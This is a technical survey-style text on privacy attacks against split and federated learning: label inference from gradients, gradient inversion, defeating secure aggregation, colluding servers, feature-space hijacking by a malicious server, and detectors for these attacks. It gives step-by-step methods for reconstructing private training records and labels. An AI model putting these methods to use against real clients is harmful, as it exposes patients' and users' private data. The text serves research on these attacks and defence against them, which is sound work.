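A classifier with $C$ classes ends in $C$ scores, the logits $z_1, \dots, z_C$. The softmax function turns them into probabilities, $p_i = e^{z_i} / \sum_j e^{z_j}$, and the cross-entropy loss is $\ell = -\log p_c$, where $c$ is the true class. Substituting one into the other gives

$$\ell = -z_c + \log \sum_j e^{z_j}, \qquad \frac{\partial \ell}{\partial z_i} = p_i - y_i,$$

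where $y_i$ is 1 for the true class and 0 for all others. Every probability lies strictly between 0 and 1, so the gradient is negative for the true class and positive for every other class.

Suppose there are three classes, the model predicts $p = (0.7, 0.2, 0.1)$, and class 2 is true. Then

$$p - y = (0.7,\ 0.2,\ 0.1) - (0,\ 1,\ 0) = (0.7,\ -0.8,\ 0.1).$$

Anyone who sees these three numbers can tell the label from which one is negative, without knowing the record or any of the weights. If a U-shaped client's tail contained only the softmax and the loss, the client would send exactly this vector to the main server.

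If the tail has one more layer, with weights $W_L$, the client sends $(p - y)W_L$ instead of $p - y$. The signs no longer line up with the classes, but the direction of the vector still depends on the label. Suppose one record of class 2 gives $p - y = (0.7, -0.8, 0.1)$. A second record of class 2 might give $(0.3, -0.5, 0.2)$. Its cosine similarity with the first vector is 0.96, where 1 means the same direction and −1 the opposite one. A class 1 record with the same prediction as the first gives $(-0.3, 0.2, 0.1)$, with a similarity of −0.90. Multiplying by $W_L$ distorts the angles but tends to keep records of one class together.

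*Clustering Label Inference Attack against Practical Split Learning* (Liu and Lyu, 2022) describes how a server can infer training labels from cut-layer gradients. The server collects the gradients, scales them to equal length and sorts them into as many clusters as there are classes. It then names each cluster using one labelled example per class. When the cut was at the last layer, the attack recovered every training label on all six image datasets tested, including CIFAR-100 with its 100 classes. When the cut was just after the first layer, so that the gradient had passed back through nearly the whole network, accuracy was still 99.9% on MNIST and 96.4% on microscope images of possible tumours. It fell to 74.5% on CIFAR-10 and 22.1% on CIFAR-100, where guessing would get about 1%. Keeping more of the final layers on the client therefore protects the labels only when the task is hard, and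 it gives the client back the computation that splitting was meant to remove.

Other attackers search for the label that would reproduce the observed gradient, or train a substitute for the client's tail, as Liu and colleagues describe in their survey. *ExPLoit* (2021) does both, adjusting a substitute network and a set of guessed labels until they reproduce the gradients. It recovered 99.96% of the labels on CIFAR-10. *Oops!... They Stole it Again* (2025) describes an attack that infers continuous labels, such as prices, from gradients. In a language model, label inference can recover text.

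### Label inference from gradient length

With two classes, an attacker may not even need the gradients' directions to infer labels. *Label Leakage and Protection in Two-party Split Learning* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2021) considers vertical federated learning between an advertising platform and an advertiser. The platform runs the first layers on its viewing records and sends the activations to the advertiser. The advertiser, which knows who bought the product, computes the loss and returns a gradient for each viewer. The platform is the attacker because it lacks the labels. In a U-shaped split, the main server is in the same position. The attack does not apply to basic SplitFed, where the main server already holds the labels.

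Let $p$ be the predicted probability of a purchase, $y$ the label and $h$ the advertiser's part of the network. The gradient for one viewer is $g = (p - y)\nabla h$, so its length is

$$\lVert g \rVert = |p - y| \cdot \lVert \nabla h \rVert.$$

Purchases are rare. If 5% of viewers buy and the model predicts about 0.05 for everyone, $|p - y|$ is 0.05 for a viewer who did not buy and 0.95 for one who did. The other factor in the gradient's length, $\lVert \nabla h \rVert$, is similar for both groups, so the buyers' gradients are roughly 19 times as long and the platform can pick out buyers by sorting the gradients by length. Li and colleagues scored how well length separates the two groups, with 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation. When they trained on Criteo, a large collection of advertising records, the scores stayed above 0.9 during the first 500 steps.

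The direction of the gradient worked even better and reached 1. When the network uses common activation functions, the vectors $\nabla h$ for any two viewers point in broadly the same direction. The sign of $p - y$, which is negative for buyers and positive for everyone else, then determines whether two gradients point in similar or opposite directions. The test assumed that the platform knew one buyer's gradient, but a platform that knew only that buyers are the minority could compare all the gradients and pick out the smaller group.

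*Training on Fake Labels* (2024) proposes rescaling the gradients in a batch to a common length, which defeats the sorting attack but leaves their directions unchanged. The sender also cannot obscure the gradients by averaging or shuffling them because, as Li and colleagues point out, each row belongs to one example, and the receiver needs it in its proper place to update its own layers correctly.

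### The gradient that exposed the decoys

A returned gradient can also undo a defence applied to the activations. Politis and Pappas (2026), in *Privacy Failure in Split-LLM Training, The Returned Gradient Nullifies the Decoys*, studied a U-shaped system that trains Qwen3-0.6B, a language model with about 600 million weights, using text from Wikipedia. The client is a trusted machine, and the main server is an untrusted cloud machine.

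The trusted machine heavily disguised its activations. It compressed each row to 64 numbers, limited the length of the rows, added noise, and applied a new secret rotation and reordering to every request. Each 80-row frame it sent mixed 32 real rows with 48 decoys, which were made from real text so that their content would not look unusual.

The cloud then ran its layers on all 80 rows and returned the results. The trusted machine computed the loss from only the 32 real rows and sent the gradient back to the cloud without protection. This gradient revealed which rows were real, because a row that doesn't affect the loss has a gradient of exactly zero, so the other 48 rows of every returned frame were all zeros. The cloud needed no training or statistics to tell the real rows from the rest. Politis and Pappas ran the system with nine random seeds, and in each run the cloud could use the zeros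 to identify the real rows in all 4,096 frames.

This told the cloud which rows mattered, but almost nothing about the tokens behind them. Politis and Pappas trained a probe to identify the token behind each row and compared it with always guessing the most common token, which is right about 5 to 6% of the time. With the gradients, the probe beat that guess by 0.65 to 1.50 percentage points, while a control probe trained on shuffled labels showed no advantage. Most of the probe's advantage came from the activations, so the gradients mainly helped the cloud rule out the decoys.

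The system had nevertheless passed its privacy evaluation, because the evaluation covered only attacks on the activations. A system passed if a probe beat the constant guess by no more than one percentage point, after a margin for statistical error. However, that configuration damaged the model too much to be useful, so the failure might have been specific to an impractical setting. Politis and Pappas therefore repeated the test with four layers on the cloud instead of eleven. All six runs, three on each of two sets of text, passed the forward-only privacy check and the model quality check. When the probe also received the gradient, all six failed, at 1.4 to 2.2 points against the one-point limit.

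The repair limited each row's gradient to a length of 0.01 and added Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.0035 to each of its 64 numbers. The noise in a row has a length of about $0.0035 \times \sqrt{64} = 0.028$, nearly three times the longest gradient a real row can have, so real rows and decoys look much alike. In three repaired runs, the zeros revealed the real rows in none of the 1,024 frames, and every probe did no better than guessing. The repair raised the loss on held-out text by about 0.01 nats, which means the model gave the correct next token roughly 1% less probability. The quality check allowed a rise of 0.35 nats.

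The runs that tested the repair were short (2,000 steps), used a small model and had one of the disguises switched off. Politis and Pappas did not measure what the cloud could learn by combining observations from many steps. The same mechanism can also leak information in ordinary U-shaped training. Clients often pad short texts to a standard length and leave the padding out of the loss, which can let the main server work out each text's length from the zero rows.

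### Dividing a model update to get the input

The aggregation server receives no activations, but in the simplest case an update gives it the record exactly. Let the client's first layer be fully connected, with output $z = Wx + b$, where $b$ is a list of constants called biases. For one record, the chain rule gives

$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial W_{ij}} = \frac{\partial \ell}{\partial z_i}\, x_j, \qquad \frac{\partial \ell}{\partial b_i} = \frac{\partial \ell}{\partial z_i}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad x_j = \frac{\partial \ell / \partial W_{ij}}{\partial \ell / \partial b_i}.$$

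If the record is $x = (0.2, 0.9, 0.5)$ and the gradient at one output is −0.4, that output's weight gradients are $(-0.08, -0.36, -0.20)$ and its bias gradient is −0.4. Dividing the weight gradients by the bias gradient gives the record. This works for any output with a nonzero gradient.

If the client takes a single plain training step, the server can recover the gradient by dividing the update by $-\eta$, the negative of the learning rate. *Federated Art Chase* (2026) captured the gradient inside the client and found zero difference from the server's version. After several local steps, or with an optimiser that carries momentum from earlier steps, the update is no longer a scaled gradient.

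Tables of patient or customer data are therefore the most exposed. Rotations can hide a table from the main server but not from the aggregation server, because the update contains the record itself.

Batching partly protects individual records because the server sees only the sum of their gradient contributions. Dividing the weight gradient by the bias gradient then gives a weighted blend of the records, unless some output responded to only one of them. Convolutional layers blend the input even for a single record, because their gradient sums over all the patches of the image.

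*Practical Feasibility of Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning* describes a Swedish pilot in which two healthcare providers trained a model on tabular data to predict readmission after heart failure. The Swedish Authority for Privacy Protection concluded that the local model weights might contain sensitive information that an attack could expose, and the project was not extended. The authority has since come to view federated learning more favourably, provided that each project assesses its specific risks.

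### Gradient matching

For deeper networks and larger batches, attackers use a more general method that goes back to *Deep Leakage from Gradients* (2019). The attacker guesses an input and a label, computes the gradient they would produce, and adjusts the guess until that gradient resembles the one the client sent:

$$\hat{x}, \hat{y} = \arg\min_{x, y}\ d\big(\nabla_W \ell(x, y),\ \nabla_W \ell(x^*, y^*)\big).$$

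Here $x^*$ and $y^*$ are the private input and label, and $d$ measures the distance between two gradients. The attack resembles the search for an input that reproduces known activations, except that the attacker matches gradients. The first demonstrations used small networks. *Inverting Gradients* (2020) extended the method to realistic deep networks by comparing the directions of the two gradients and adding a total-variation term.

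In federated learning, the server has everything it needs for gradient matching. In SplitFed, the aggregation server holds only the client's layers and cannot compute the loss, so it would have to guess the cut-layer gradients as well as the records. On its own, it can therefore do less than results from federated learning suggest. Those results apply much more directly to designs that give the aggregation server the complete model.

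The method is strongest against a single record. *CENSOR* (2025), which proposes a defence, describes a batch size of one as the easiest setting to attack and tests the defence there. Larger batches are harder to attack because many combinations of inputs can produce nearly the same averaged gradient. The attack also becomes harder when the client takes several local steps. *Data Leakage in Federated Averaging* (2022) gives three reasons: the client computes most of its gradients on intermediate weights that the server never receives, each step uses a different batch, and the labels change along with the weights from step to step.

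Recent attacks have overcome much of this difficulty, at least on small networks. *A Path Integral Surrogate for Multi-Step Gradient Inversion in Federated Learning* (Ghosh and Bhattacharya, 2026) describes an attack that uses the client's weights before and after local training, both of which the server knows. The attack draws a curve between the two sets of weights and averages the gradients at seven places along it to imitate the client's accumulated update. It adjusts the curve and the guessed images together. On CIFAR-100, after 100 local steps, the rebuilt images had an SSIM of 0.868 and a mean squared error of about 0.002 on pixel values from 0 to 1. After 250 steps, the SSIM was 0.778 and the error about 0.005. The direction-matching attack from 2020, built for a single step, reached an SSIM of only 0.384 after 100 steps and 0.221 after 250.

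Those experiments used networks with two convolutional and two fully connected layers. *Practical Feasibility* tested modern architectures at realistic image sizes and concluded that an honest-but-curious server is unlikely to reconstruct images by gradient matching, even when the client trains on one image at a time. The attack failed on three object detectors, including the transformer-based DETR, in normal training mode. One of them, YOLOv8-nano, became vulnerable when clients trained it in the mode meant for making predictions. The attacker had the correct labels, which strengthens the negative result, but the tests excluded attackers with a generative model of similar images, who can do considerably better.

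The two findings are compatible, since small networks trained on small images leak badly and large modern ones mostly resist this attack. A SplitFed client holds a few early layers, so resistance measured on a complete modern network does not show that those layers would resist an attacker who could obtain the rest of the network.

### Exact sentences from an averaged update

Text seemed harder to recover than images because an attacker cannot gradually change one word into another. Earlier attacks on text also failed when the number of tokens behind an update approached the model's hidden dimension (the length of the vector that represents each token inside the model). An update averaged over several clients normally involves more tokens than that.

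Shrikanth, Dambalkar and colleagues (2026), in *Stealing Exact Training Data from Other Clients during Federated Learning*, passed it in November 2026, and their attacker is another client rather than the server. In federated averaging every client receives the global model before and after each round, and the difference between the two reveals the averaged gradient $G$. A client that knows its own gradient $G_{\mathrm{adv}}$ and the number of clients $c$ can subtract its own share:

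$$R = \frac{cG - G_{\mathrm{adv}}}{c - 1}.$$

$R$ is the average gradient of all the other clients. The attacker then goes through the following loop.

1. It finds out which tokens the others used. In models that keep separate tables for reading and writing tokens, only the tokens that occurred have nonzero rows in the gradient of the reading table.
2. It builds candidate sentences from those tokens one word at a time, keeping the continuations that best fit the gradient and read most naturally.
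3. It computes the gradient that each candidate would have caused, and accepts the candidate only if several of its tokens show up in $R$ at a consistent strength.
4. It subtracts the gradients of the accepted sentences from $R$, which exposes weaker traces of the others, and starts again.

With four clients holding 32 film-review snippets each, the attack on the small Pythia-160M model recovered 100 of 128 sentences word for word. The first pass found 51, and subtracting them allowed the attack to find another 49. The best result above the old limit was 80.2% of sentences, from updates covering up to four times as many tokens as the hidden dimension. Three earlier attacks recovered no complete sentence in any setting.

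The attack's recovery approached zero when the average covered very many tokens. Accepted sentences were almost always genuine in tests on short texts, but a third were wrong in tests on longer emails, capped at 96 tokens. The full method works only on models whose layers compute attention and the feed-forward step in parallel, as Pythia's do, and a reduced version for other models is less precise. Limiting gradient length made no difference, but every amount of noise that Shrikanth and colleagues tried stopped exact recovery.

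The complete attack needs the whole model, which SplitFed clients do not have, but its first step needs much less. If clients train the table that turns tokens into vectors, any participant who can isolate another client's update can list the tokens in that client's text. On Pythia-160M, this step found 866 of the 921 tokens used, with no false positives.

### Secure aggregation

The aggregation server needs only the sum of the clients' contributions, so clients can hide the individual ones. Secure aggregation does this with random masks that cancel when the server adds the contributions. Suppose three clients contribute the values 4, 7 and 2, and all arithmetic is modulo 100, so only the remainder after division by 100 is kept. Each pair of clients agrees on a secret random number: 58 for clients 1 and 2, 91 for clients 1 and 3, and 36 for clients 2 and 3. In each pair, the lower-numbered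 client adds the secret to its value and the other subtracts it from its own.

| | Value | Masks | Sent to the server |
|---|---|---|---|
| Client 1 | 4 | + 58 + 91 | 53 |
| Client 2 | 7 | − 58 + 36 | 85 |
| Client 3 | 2 | − 91 − 36 | 75 |

The server adds 53, 85 and 75 to get 213, which is 13 modulo 100, the correct sum of 4, 7 and 2. Each masked number on its own could hide any value from 0 to 99. Real systems do this for every weight in the update, with a much larger modulus, and can remove the masks of clients that drop out.

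The server still learns the sum, and colluding clients can help it narrow down the others' values. If client 3 reveals its value, the server knows that clients 1 and 2 contributed 11 between them. If client 2 also reveals its value, the server can work out client 1's. *An Efficient and Multi-private Key Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning* (2023) proves its scheme secure against a server colluding with up to $N-2$ of $N$ clients, which for three clients means one colluder. The sum can be revealing even without collusion, since the attack on averaged text starts from the kind of average that secure aggregation would release.

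A malicious aggregation server can get around the masks because it also distributes the model. *Eluding Secure Aggregation in Federated Learning via Model Inconsistency* (2021) describes a server that sends different models to different clients. In the example, the server could send clients 2 and 3 weights that stop their layers from responding to any input, so that their gradients are zero. The masks still cancel, and the sum is now 4, client 1's value. The paper concludes that secure aggregation gives users no additional security against a malicious server. In SplitFed, an honest main server might notice the attack if it checks the activations, because layers that ignore their input produce the same activations for every record.

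The server can also design the model to recover individual records from gradients summed over many clients. *Robbing the Fed* (2021) places a fully connected layer near the start, whose outputs all measure the same property of the input, such as the brightness of an image, but switch on at different thresholds. Outputs with neighbouring thresholds respond to almost the same images, so subtracting one's gradient from the other's leaves only the contribution of images whose brightness lies between the two thresholds. If there is exactly one such image, dividing the resulting weight gradient by the resulting bias gradient recovers it.

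Sparse updates have a similar weakness. If only one client contributes to an entry, for example because nobody else used a particular word, the sum for that entry is that client's own value. *Per-element Secure Aggregation against Data Reconstruction Attacks in Federated Learning* (2025) presents a method that reveals an entry's sum only if enough honest clients contributed to it, but the method also shows the server which entries each client changed.

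Clients can defend against some of this by inspecting the model they receive. *Hear No Evil* (2025) describes a statistical check that clients run on the weights before training to flag suspicious changes. *TIGER* (2026) notes that clients may be able to detect malicious attacks if they can audit the model. The masks also do not stop the server from tampering with the finished average. *When the Aggregator Cheats* (2026) suggests protocols that verify the sum, but describes their overhead as high for language models with billions of weights.

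Secure aggregation cannot protect the activations, because the main server needs more than their sum. A neural network is not linear, so running the sum of two clients' activations through its layers does not give the sum of the two results. For example, the ReLU function outputs 0 and 5 for inputs of −3 and 5, a total of 5, but outputs 2 for the sum of those inputs. The main server must also return a gradient for every record, which it can compute only from that record's own activations and label. Masks could work in designs that average the clients' activations before the server's first layer, but the server would then train on blends of different people's records.

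### What the two servers gain by colluding

If the two servers share what they have, the main server can use the client-side weights to attack the activations. A colluding client could also make this possible, but it could supply only the averaged weights from the start of the round. The aggregation server can supply those and each client's own weights from the end of the round.

The servers can also separate the records in a batch. Take a client whose only layer is fully connected, with two inputs and two outputs, and a batch of two records, $x_1 = (3, 1)$ and $x_2 = (2, 5)$. Their cut-layer gradients are $(0.5, -0.2)$ and $(0.1, 0.4)$. The weight gradients for the two outputs, summed over the batch, are

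$$0.5\,x_1 + 0.1\,x_2 = (1.7,\ 1.0), \qquad -0.2\,x_1 + 0.4\,x_2 = (0.2,\ 1.8).$$

The aggregation server receives only the right-hand sides. Dividing them by the bias gradients, 0.6 and 0.2, gives roughly $(2.8, 1.7)$ and $(1, 9)$, neither of which is a record. The main server computed the coefficients on the left. Together, the two servers have two equations in two unknowns for each input column, and solving them recovers both records exactly.

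In general, a layer with $m$ outputs gives $m$ equations for each column of the update, enough to separate up to $m$ records if their gradients are linearly independent. This works even when the layer compresses its input. With 1,000 inputs and 100 outputs, the activations and weights give only 100 equations for the 1,000 unknown values in a record, but combining the update with the cut-layer gradients can still recover a batch of 50 records. The method also works after several local steps of plain gradient descent, because the layer's input is the same raw record at every step and the main server knows the gradient from each one. Each extra record adds an unknown, so a client with far more records than the layer has outputs is safer.

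Secure aggregation does not prevent this. If $x_1$ and $x_2$ belonged to different clients, the masks would cancel and the servers would have the same sums and coefficients as before. Masking only increases the number of records that the servers must separate by solving the equations.

In a U-shaped split the aggregation server also holds the clients' tails, so the main server can run its output for a record through a client's tail with every possible label and see which label produces the gradient the client sent. *Evaluating Privacy Leakage in Split Learning* (Qiu, Leontiadis and colleagues, 2023) tested an attack of this kind by a server that knows the client's weights. In the system tested, the server runs the first layers on its own data, and the client adds private features, computes the loss and returns the gradient. The server tries every combination of private features and label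 and keeps the one whose gradient is closest to the one the client returned.

A census dataset had 840 combinations, which took about 17 seconds per person to check. The attack recovered every label on all three datasets, in both split learning and federated split learning. On the census data, it also recovered sex, race, marital status and family relationship with F1 scores above 0.95 (1 is perfect). On a large advertising dataset, the scores for private features were mostly between 0.8 and 0.9. Hiding more features made them harder to recover. With seven hidden, the score for race fell to 0.25, but the attack still recovered every label.

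Shabbir and colleagues also list collusion as a way around secure aggregation. The practical safeguard is to have the two servers run by organisations that have no reason to cooperate. Averaging takes little computing power, and Thapa and colleagues suggest that the aggregation server can run on the clients' local network. A group of hospitals could therefore run it themselves and rent only the main server from a cloud company. The cloud company would then need help from inside the group to obtain the weights, though any one hospital could give it the averaged weights.

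## A malicious server: steering the client's layers with false gradients

Unlike an honest-but-curious main server, a malicious one can change what later activations contain, because clients train their layers on the gradient it returns. In step 5 of a SplitFed round, client $k$ updates its weights using only the cut-layer gradient $dA_k$ and its own layers, not the loss the clients agreed to minimise. If the server picks some other function $L$ of the activations and returns $\partial L / \partial A_k$, the client trains its layers to minimise $L$ instead.

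Suppose the client has one fully connected layer, $A = Wx$, and its activations for a record are $(0.4, -1.2)$. To push them towards $(1, 0)$, a malicious server returns $(-0.6, -1.2)$, the gradient of half the squared distance to that target. The client's ordinary update changes the activations by $-\eta\lVert x \rVert^2$ times this gradient. If $\eta\lVert x \rVert^2 = 0.1$, they become $(0.46, -1.08)$, a tenth of the way to the target. A gradient from an honest server would also be a pair of small numbers, so the client has no obvious reason for suspicion.

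A split learning client holds only part of the network and has to trust the server to decide what that part learns, whereas a federated learning client holds the whole network and can test whether it is learning the right task.

### Feature-space hijacking

In *Unleashing the Tiger*, Pasquini, Ateniese and Bernaschi used this control to build a reconstruction attack they called feature-space hijacking. The server has no information about the client's weights, the architecture of its layers or the task. It has only auxiliary data, such as other photographs of faces, which can be unlabelled and need not overlap with the private records.

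FORA, the passive attack that matches activations directly, trains a substitute to imitate the client. Hijacking reverses this and trains the client to imitate a network that the server can already invert. The server cannot compare the two networks on the private records, which it does not have, so it makes their activations statistically indistinguishable instead. It uses three networks of its own:

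- The pilot $\tilde{f}$ turns images into activations of the same size as the client's. Pasquini and colleagues keep it small and simple, so that its activations are easy to invert and easy for the client to imitate.
- The inverse $\tilde{f}^{-1}$ turns the pilot's activations back into images.
- The discriminator $d$ estimates the probability that a set of activations came from the pilot. It replaces the layers that the server should be training.

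In each training step of the setup phase, the client follows the protocol and the server does the following, where $X$ is the client's private batch and $X'$ is a batch of auxiliary images.

1. It receives the client's activations $A = f_C(X)$.
2. It trains the pilot and the inverse together to reproduce the auxiliary images, by minimising
$$L_{\text{pilot}} = \mathrm{MSE}\big(\tilde{f}^{-1}(\tilde{f}(X')),\ X'\big).$$
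3. It trains the discriminator to give the pilot's activations a high probability and the client's a low one, by minimising
$$L_d = \log\big(1 - d(\tilde{f}(X'))\big) + \log d(A).$$
4. It computes a loss that falls as the discriminator mistakes the client's activations for the pilot's,
$$L_C = \log\big(1 - d(A)\big),$$
and returns $\partial L_C / \partial A$ to the client as if it were the cut-layer gradient.

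The client then updates its weights as usual, which makes its activations become more like the pilot's. In the inference phase, the server feeds the client's activations to the inverse network and gets an approximation of the private images, $\hat{X} = \tilde{f}^{-1}(f_C(X))$.

Two sets of activations can have the same overall distribution without matching image by image. In principle, the client could learn to represent every 3 the way the pilot represents a 7, and the discriminator would not detect the mismatch. The loss functions do not rule this out, so the evidence that the attack works comes from experiments.

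### What the attack recovers

Pasquini and colleagues tested their attack on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST, CelebA and Omniglot, a set of handwritten characters in 1,623 classes. The server needed about 1,000 training steps to rebuild MNIST and Fashion-MNIST images accurately, 2,000 for Omniglot and 3,000 for CelebA. With 64 images in a batch, 1,000 steps is roughly one pass over MNIST, a small part of a normal training run. If the server needs more time, it can prolong training, because clients rely on it to report how well the model is doing.

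Each attack ran at four cuts. Keeping more layers on the client slowed the attacks but barely changed the final error, whereas passive attacks become less effective as the cut moves deeper. Depth hinders a hijacking server less because the server trains the client to compute something invertible.

The attack still works when the server's auxiliary data differs from the clients' data. Of two face collections tested, CelebA consists mostly of white adults, while UTKFace covers ages from 0 to 116 and several ethnic groups. Using either collection to attack the other gave almost the same error as using held-out images from the collection under attack. With CelebA as auxiliary data, the server recovered pictures of infants, which CelebA lacks. Tests on photographs of skin lesions from two sources gave consistent results, which matters for hospitals.

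Pasquini and colleagues also removed one digit at a time from the auxiliary MNIST images. The server could still rebuild the missing digit with only slightly higher error than the others, except for 0, which was noticeably harder to rebuild.

A server can infer one attribute of each person by replacing the inverse network with a classifier for that attribute. It then trains the pilot so that a single linear layer can predict the attribute from the activations, and steers the client towards the pilot as before. The server needs auxiliary records labelled with that attribute. Pasquini and colleagues tested this version on gender, with each face collection as private data, and every attack exceeded 90% accuracy in fewer steps than full reconstruction takes.

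Pasquini and colleagues argue that the attack carries over to SplitFed because the main server still controls what the clients' layers learn. SplitFed changes only how clients synchronise their copies of those layers. Averaging the copies should not weaken the attack, since the server steers them all towards the same pilot. SplitFed may even help the attacker, because the server receives activations from many clients at once and larger batches make the discriminator's training smoother.

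### The server can outweigh the client's own safeguards

Some clients add a privacy term to their training so that their activations carry less information about the records. One such term is the distance correlation between the records and the activations. The client's layers then minimise

$$\alpha_1 \cdot \mathrm{DCOR}\big(X, f_C(X)\big) + \alpha_2 \cdot \ell,$$

where $\ell$ is the loss for the task and the weights $\alpha_1$ and $\alpha_2$ set the balance. The client computes the privacy term itself and can choose $\alpha_1$. But the gradient of the other term comes from the server, which can replace $\ell$ with its own loss and make it as large as it likes.

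Pasquini and colleagues tested this on MNIST with values of $\alpha_1$ from 100 to 10,000. Very high values stopped the attack, but they would also have stopped an honest server from training a useful model, because the privacy term outweighed the task. When the malicious server multiplied its loss by 25, even the highest values no longer protected the images. Scaling the loss this way has the same effect as dividing the client's weight by 25, so a weight of 10,000 acts like one of 400.

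A client could limit the length of the gradients it accepts, although this would also weaken an honest server's training signal. It would not stop a subtler version of the attack, in which the server trains its pilot to produce activations that have low distance correlation with the images but can still be inverted. The client's privacy term and the server's loss would then push the client's layers in the same direction.

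Pasquini and colleagues concluded that there seemed to be no way to take control of learning away from the server "without rethinking the entire protocol from scratch". They also thought clients would struggle to notice the attack, because each client holds only part of the network and cannot test the whole. The server can mislead even clients in a U-shaped split, who compute the loss themselves. It can train a separate network to produce inputs for the client's tail that make the loss fall, while sending the client's first layers gradients only from the discriminator.

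### Detecting the attack with wrong labels

Clients can test the server for this attack because the hijacking loss $L_C$ does not contain the labels, whereas an honest server's gradients depend on them heavily. In *SplitGuard* (Erdoğan, Küpçü and Çiçek, 2021), after the first few dozen batches, the client occasionally sends a batch with random labels, for instance labelling a picture of a 1 as an 8. If an honest server has learned to recognise digits, the wrong labels produce longer gradients that point in a different direction. A hijacking server returns much the same gradients as before.

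The client collects the gradients from wrongly labelled batches in a set $F$ and the ordinary ones in a set $R$, which it splits at random into $R_1$ and $R_2$. Let $\theta$ be the angle between the summed gradients of two sets and $\Delta$ the difference between their average lengths. The client computes

$$S = \frac{\theta(F,R)\,\Delta(F,R) - \theta(R_1,R_2)\,\Delta(R_1,R_2)}{\Delta(F,R) + \Delta(R_1,R_2) + \varepsilon},$$

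where $\varepsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. If the server ignores labels, $F$ is just another random sample of gradients and $S$ should stay near zero. The client converts $S$ to a score between 0 and 1 using the sigmoid function $1/(1 + e^{-7S})$ and treats a score below 0.9 as suspicious, which means an $S$ below about 0.31.

The client discards its own updates from the wrongly labelled batches, but the server isn't told which batches those are and trains on them. The effect on accuracy was small. With fully random labels in one batch in ten, accuracy on CIFAR-10 after three passes was 63.28%, compared with 64.24% without the test, and accuracy on MNIST was slightly higher with the test than without it. The test increased the time for a pass over CIFAR-10 from 20 seconds to 24.

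Erdoğan and colleagues ran 100 attacks and 100 honest training runs on each of four datasets. SplitGuard detected every attack, but its false alarm rate depended on the rule for raising an alarm. A fast rule, which needs only one low score, detected attacks before the server had recovered much more than random noise, but it flagged 90% of honest runs on CIFAR-100. A voting rule, which averages the scores in groups of five and raises an alarm if most of the averages are low, flagged 11% of honest runs on CIFAR-100 and none on MNIST or Fashion-MNIST.

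The rates rise with the difficulty of the task because a model that classifies badly reacts less to wrong labels. On MNIST, the angle between wrongly labelled and ordinary gradients was about 60 degrees larger than the angle between two random sets of ordinary gradients, while on CIFAR the difference was only about 10 degrees.

The voting rule's caution also delays its decision, which took more than half of the first pass. On MNIST that is about 500 steps, or half of what the attack needs. By then, the images the attacker had recovered from CIFAR still lacked the distinguishing features of the originals, but those from MNIST and Fashion-MNIST were more accurate.

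Clients could slow the attacker by adding noise to the gradients they receive. Erdoğan and colleagues cite an experiment by Gawron and Stubbings in which such noise only delayed hijacking, and suggest that a client running SplitGuard could use the extra time to detect the attack. Later attacks evade some detectors, including SplitGuard.

### Detecting the attack without altering the training

A client can also look for the influence of labels without sending any false ones. Fu, Ma and colleagues (2023), in *Focusing on Pinocchio's Nose*, compare the gradients that the server returns for records with the same label and for records with different labels. In honest classification, same-label gradients tend to point in similar directions, which is also what lets a server infer labels from a U-shaped client's gradients. In hijacked training, if $z$ is the discriminator's output before the sigmoid,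 the returned gradient starts from

$$\frac{\partial L_C}{\partial z} = -\frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}},$$

which contains no label. Fu and colleagues conclude that the expected similarity is then the same for both kinds of pair. Their proof is a little too quick, because $z$ depends on the activations, and two pictures of cats may well have similar activations. The argument does explain why the difference should be much smaller than in honest training, and the experiments bear this out.

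Fu and colleagues' detector, Gradients Scrutinizer, combines the average gap between same-label and different-label similarity, how much the two sets of values overlap, and how smoothly both averages change over time. Smoothness helps because training against a discriminator is less stable than training a classifier. The team chose the settings on Fashion-MNIST and used them unchanged on MNIST, CIFAR-10, CelebA and ImageNet.

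The detector starts at step 50 and bases each verdict on ten steps, so its first verdict comes at step 59. It caught the attack at that step on all four datasets, long before the server could have recovered anything meaningful. It performed similarly in SplitFed with 100 clients, and it caught four versions of the attack that Fu and colleagues designed with full knowledge of how the detector works. The results are curves of detection scores that clearly separate honest from hijacked training, and they do not include a false-alarm percentage like SplitGuard's.

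The comparison needs several pairs of records with the same label and several with different labels. Detection still worked with batches of 16 instead of 64, but less well, and it also got worse when Fu and colleagues made the classes in MNIST uneven. This could matter a good deal in SplitFed, where a client's records may nearly all have the same label. A clinic that sees only patients with one diagnosis would have no pairs with different labels to compare.

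*SplitOut* (Erdoğan, Tekşen and colleagues, 2023) avoids this problem by giving the client examples of honest gradients. Before training, the client runs the entire network on its own machine for one pass over 1% of its data (seven to nine batches) and saves the gradients. During real training, it compares each gradient from the server with the saved ones using the local outlier factor, a standard method that measures how crowded the space around a gradient is relative to the space around its nearest neighbours. Honest gradients form a tight cluster, while malicious ones scatter widely. The client stops training if most of the last ten gradients are outliers.

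The table shows the results for SplitGuard and SplitOut over 100 runs per dataset. Detection time is the share of the first pass that the server completed before the client detected the attack.

| | Attacks caught | False alarms, MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Detection time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SplitGuard, fast rule | 100% | 1% | 9% | 20% | 90% | 1.6–12% |
| SplitGuard, voting rule | 100% | 0% | 0% | 2% | 11% | 55–70% |
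| SplitOut, 1% of the data | 100% | 0% | 0% | 2% | 14% | 1.1–1.3% |

SplitOut raises false alarms about as often as SplitGuard's voting rule but needs about ten batches instead of five hundred. It caught 98 to 100% of attacks in which the server mixed its own loss with the honest one. Its false alarms on CIFAR fell to zero when the client set aside more data for the preliminary run.

To use the detector, the client must be able to run the whole network, at least briefly. A hospital can probably do that, but a cheap sensor may not be able to. The client must also know or guess the server's architecture. When the client used a smaller network than the real one, the detector needed more than half of the client's data to bring false alarms on CIFAR close to zero.

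Even a low false-alarm rate becomes a problem when many clients run the test separately. If 100 SplitFed clients each have a 2% chance of accusing an honest server, and their errors are independent, the chance that at least one does is $1 - 0.98^{100}$, or about 87%. Under Fu and colleagues' rule, a client that detects an attack immediately stops training and warns the others. In a large group, this would interrupt most training runs with an honest server, so clients would need to compare results before acting.

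The tests also cover a narrow range of attackers. Erdoğan and colleagues note that every hijacking attack they know of aligns the client with the attacker's own network, and that a different kind of attack might not stand out. Their detector could also fail if the server behaves honestly at first and attacks later, because even honest gradients from later in training may look like outliers next to the saved ones. They say that SplitGuard and Gradients Scrutinizer share this limitation. Since hijacking needs only a few thousand steps and training may run for hundreds of thousands, an attacker could have time to wait. It is less clear whether a late attack would work, because it would have to undo what the client's layers had already learned.

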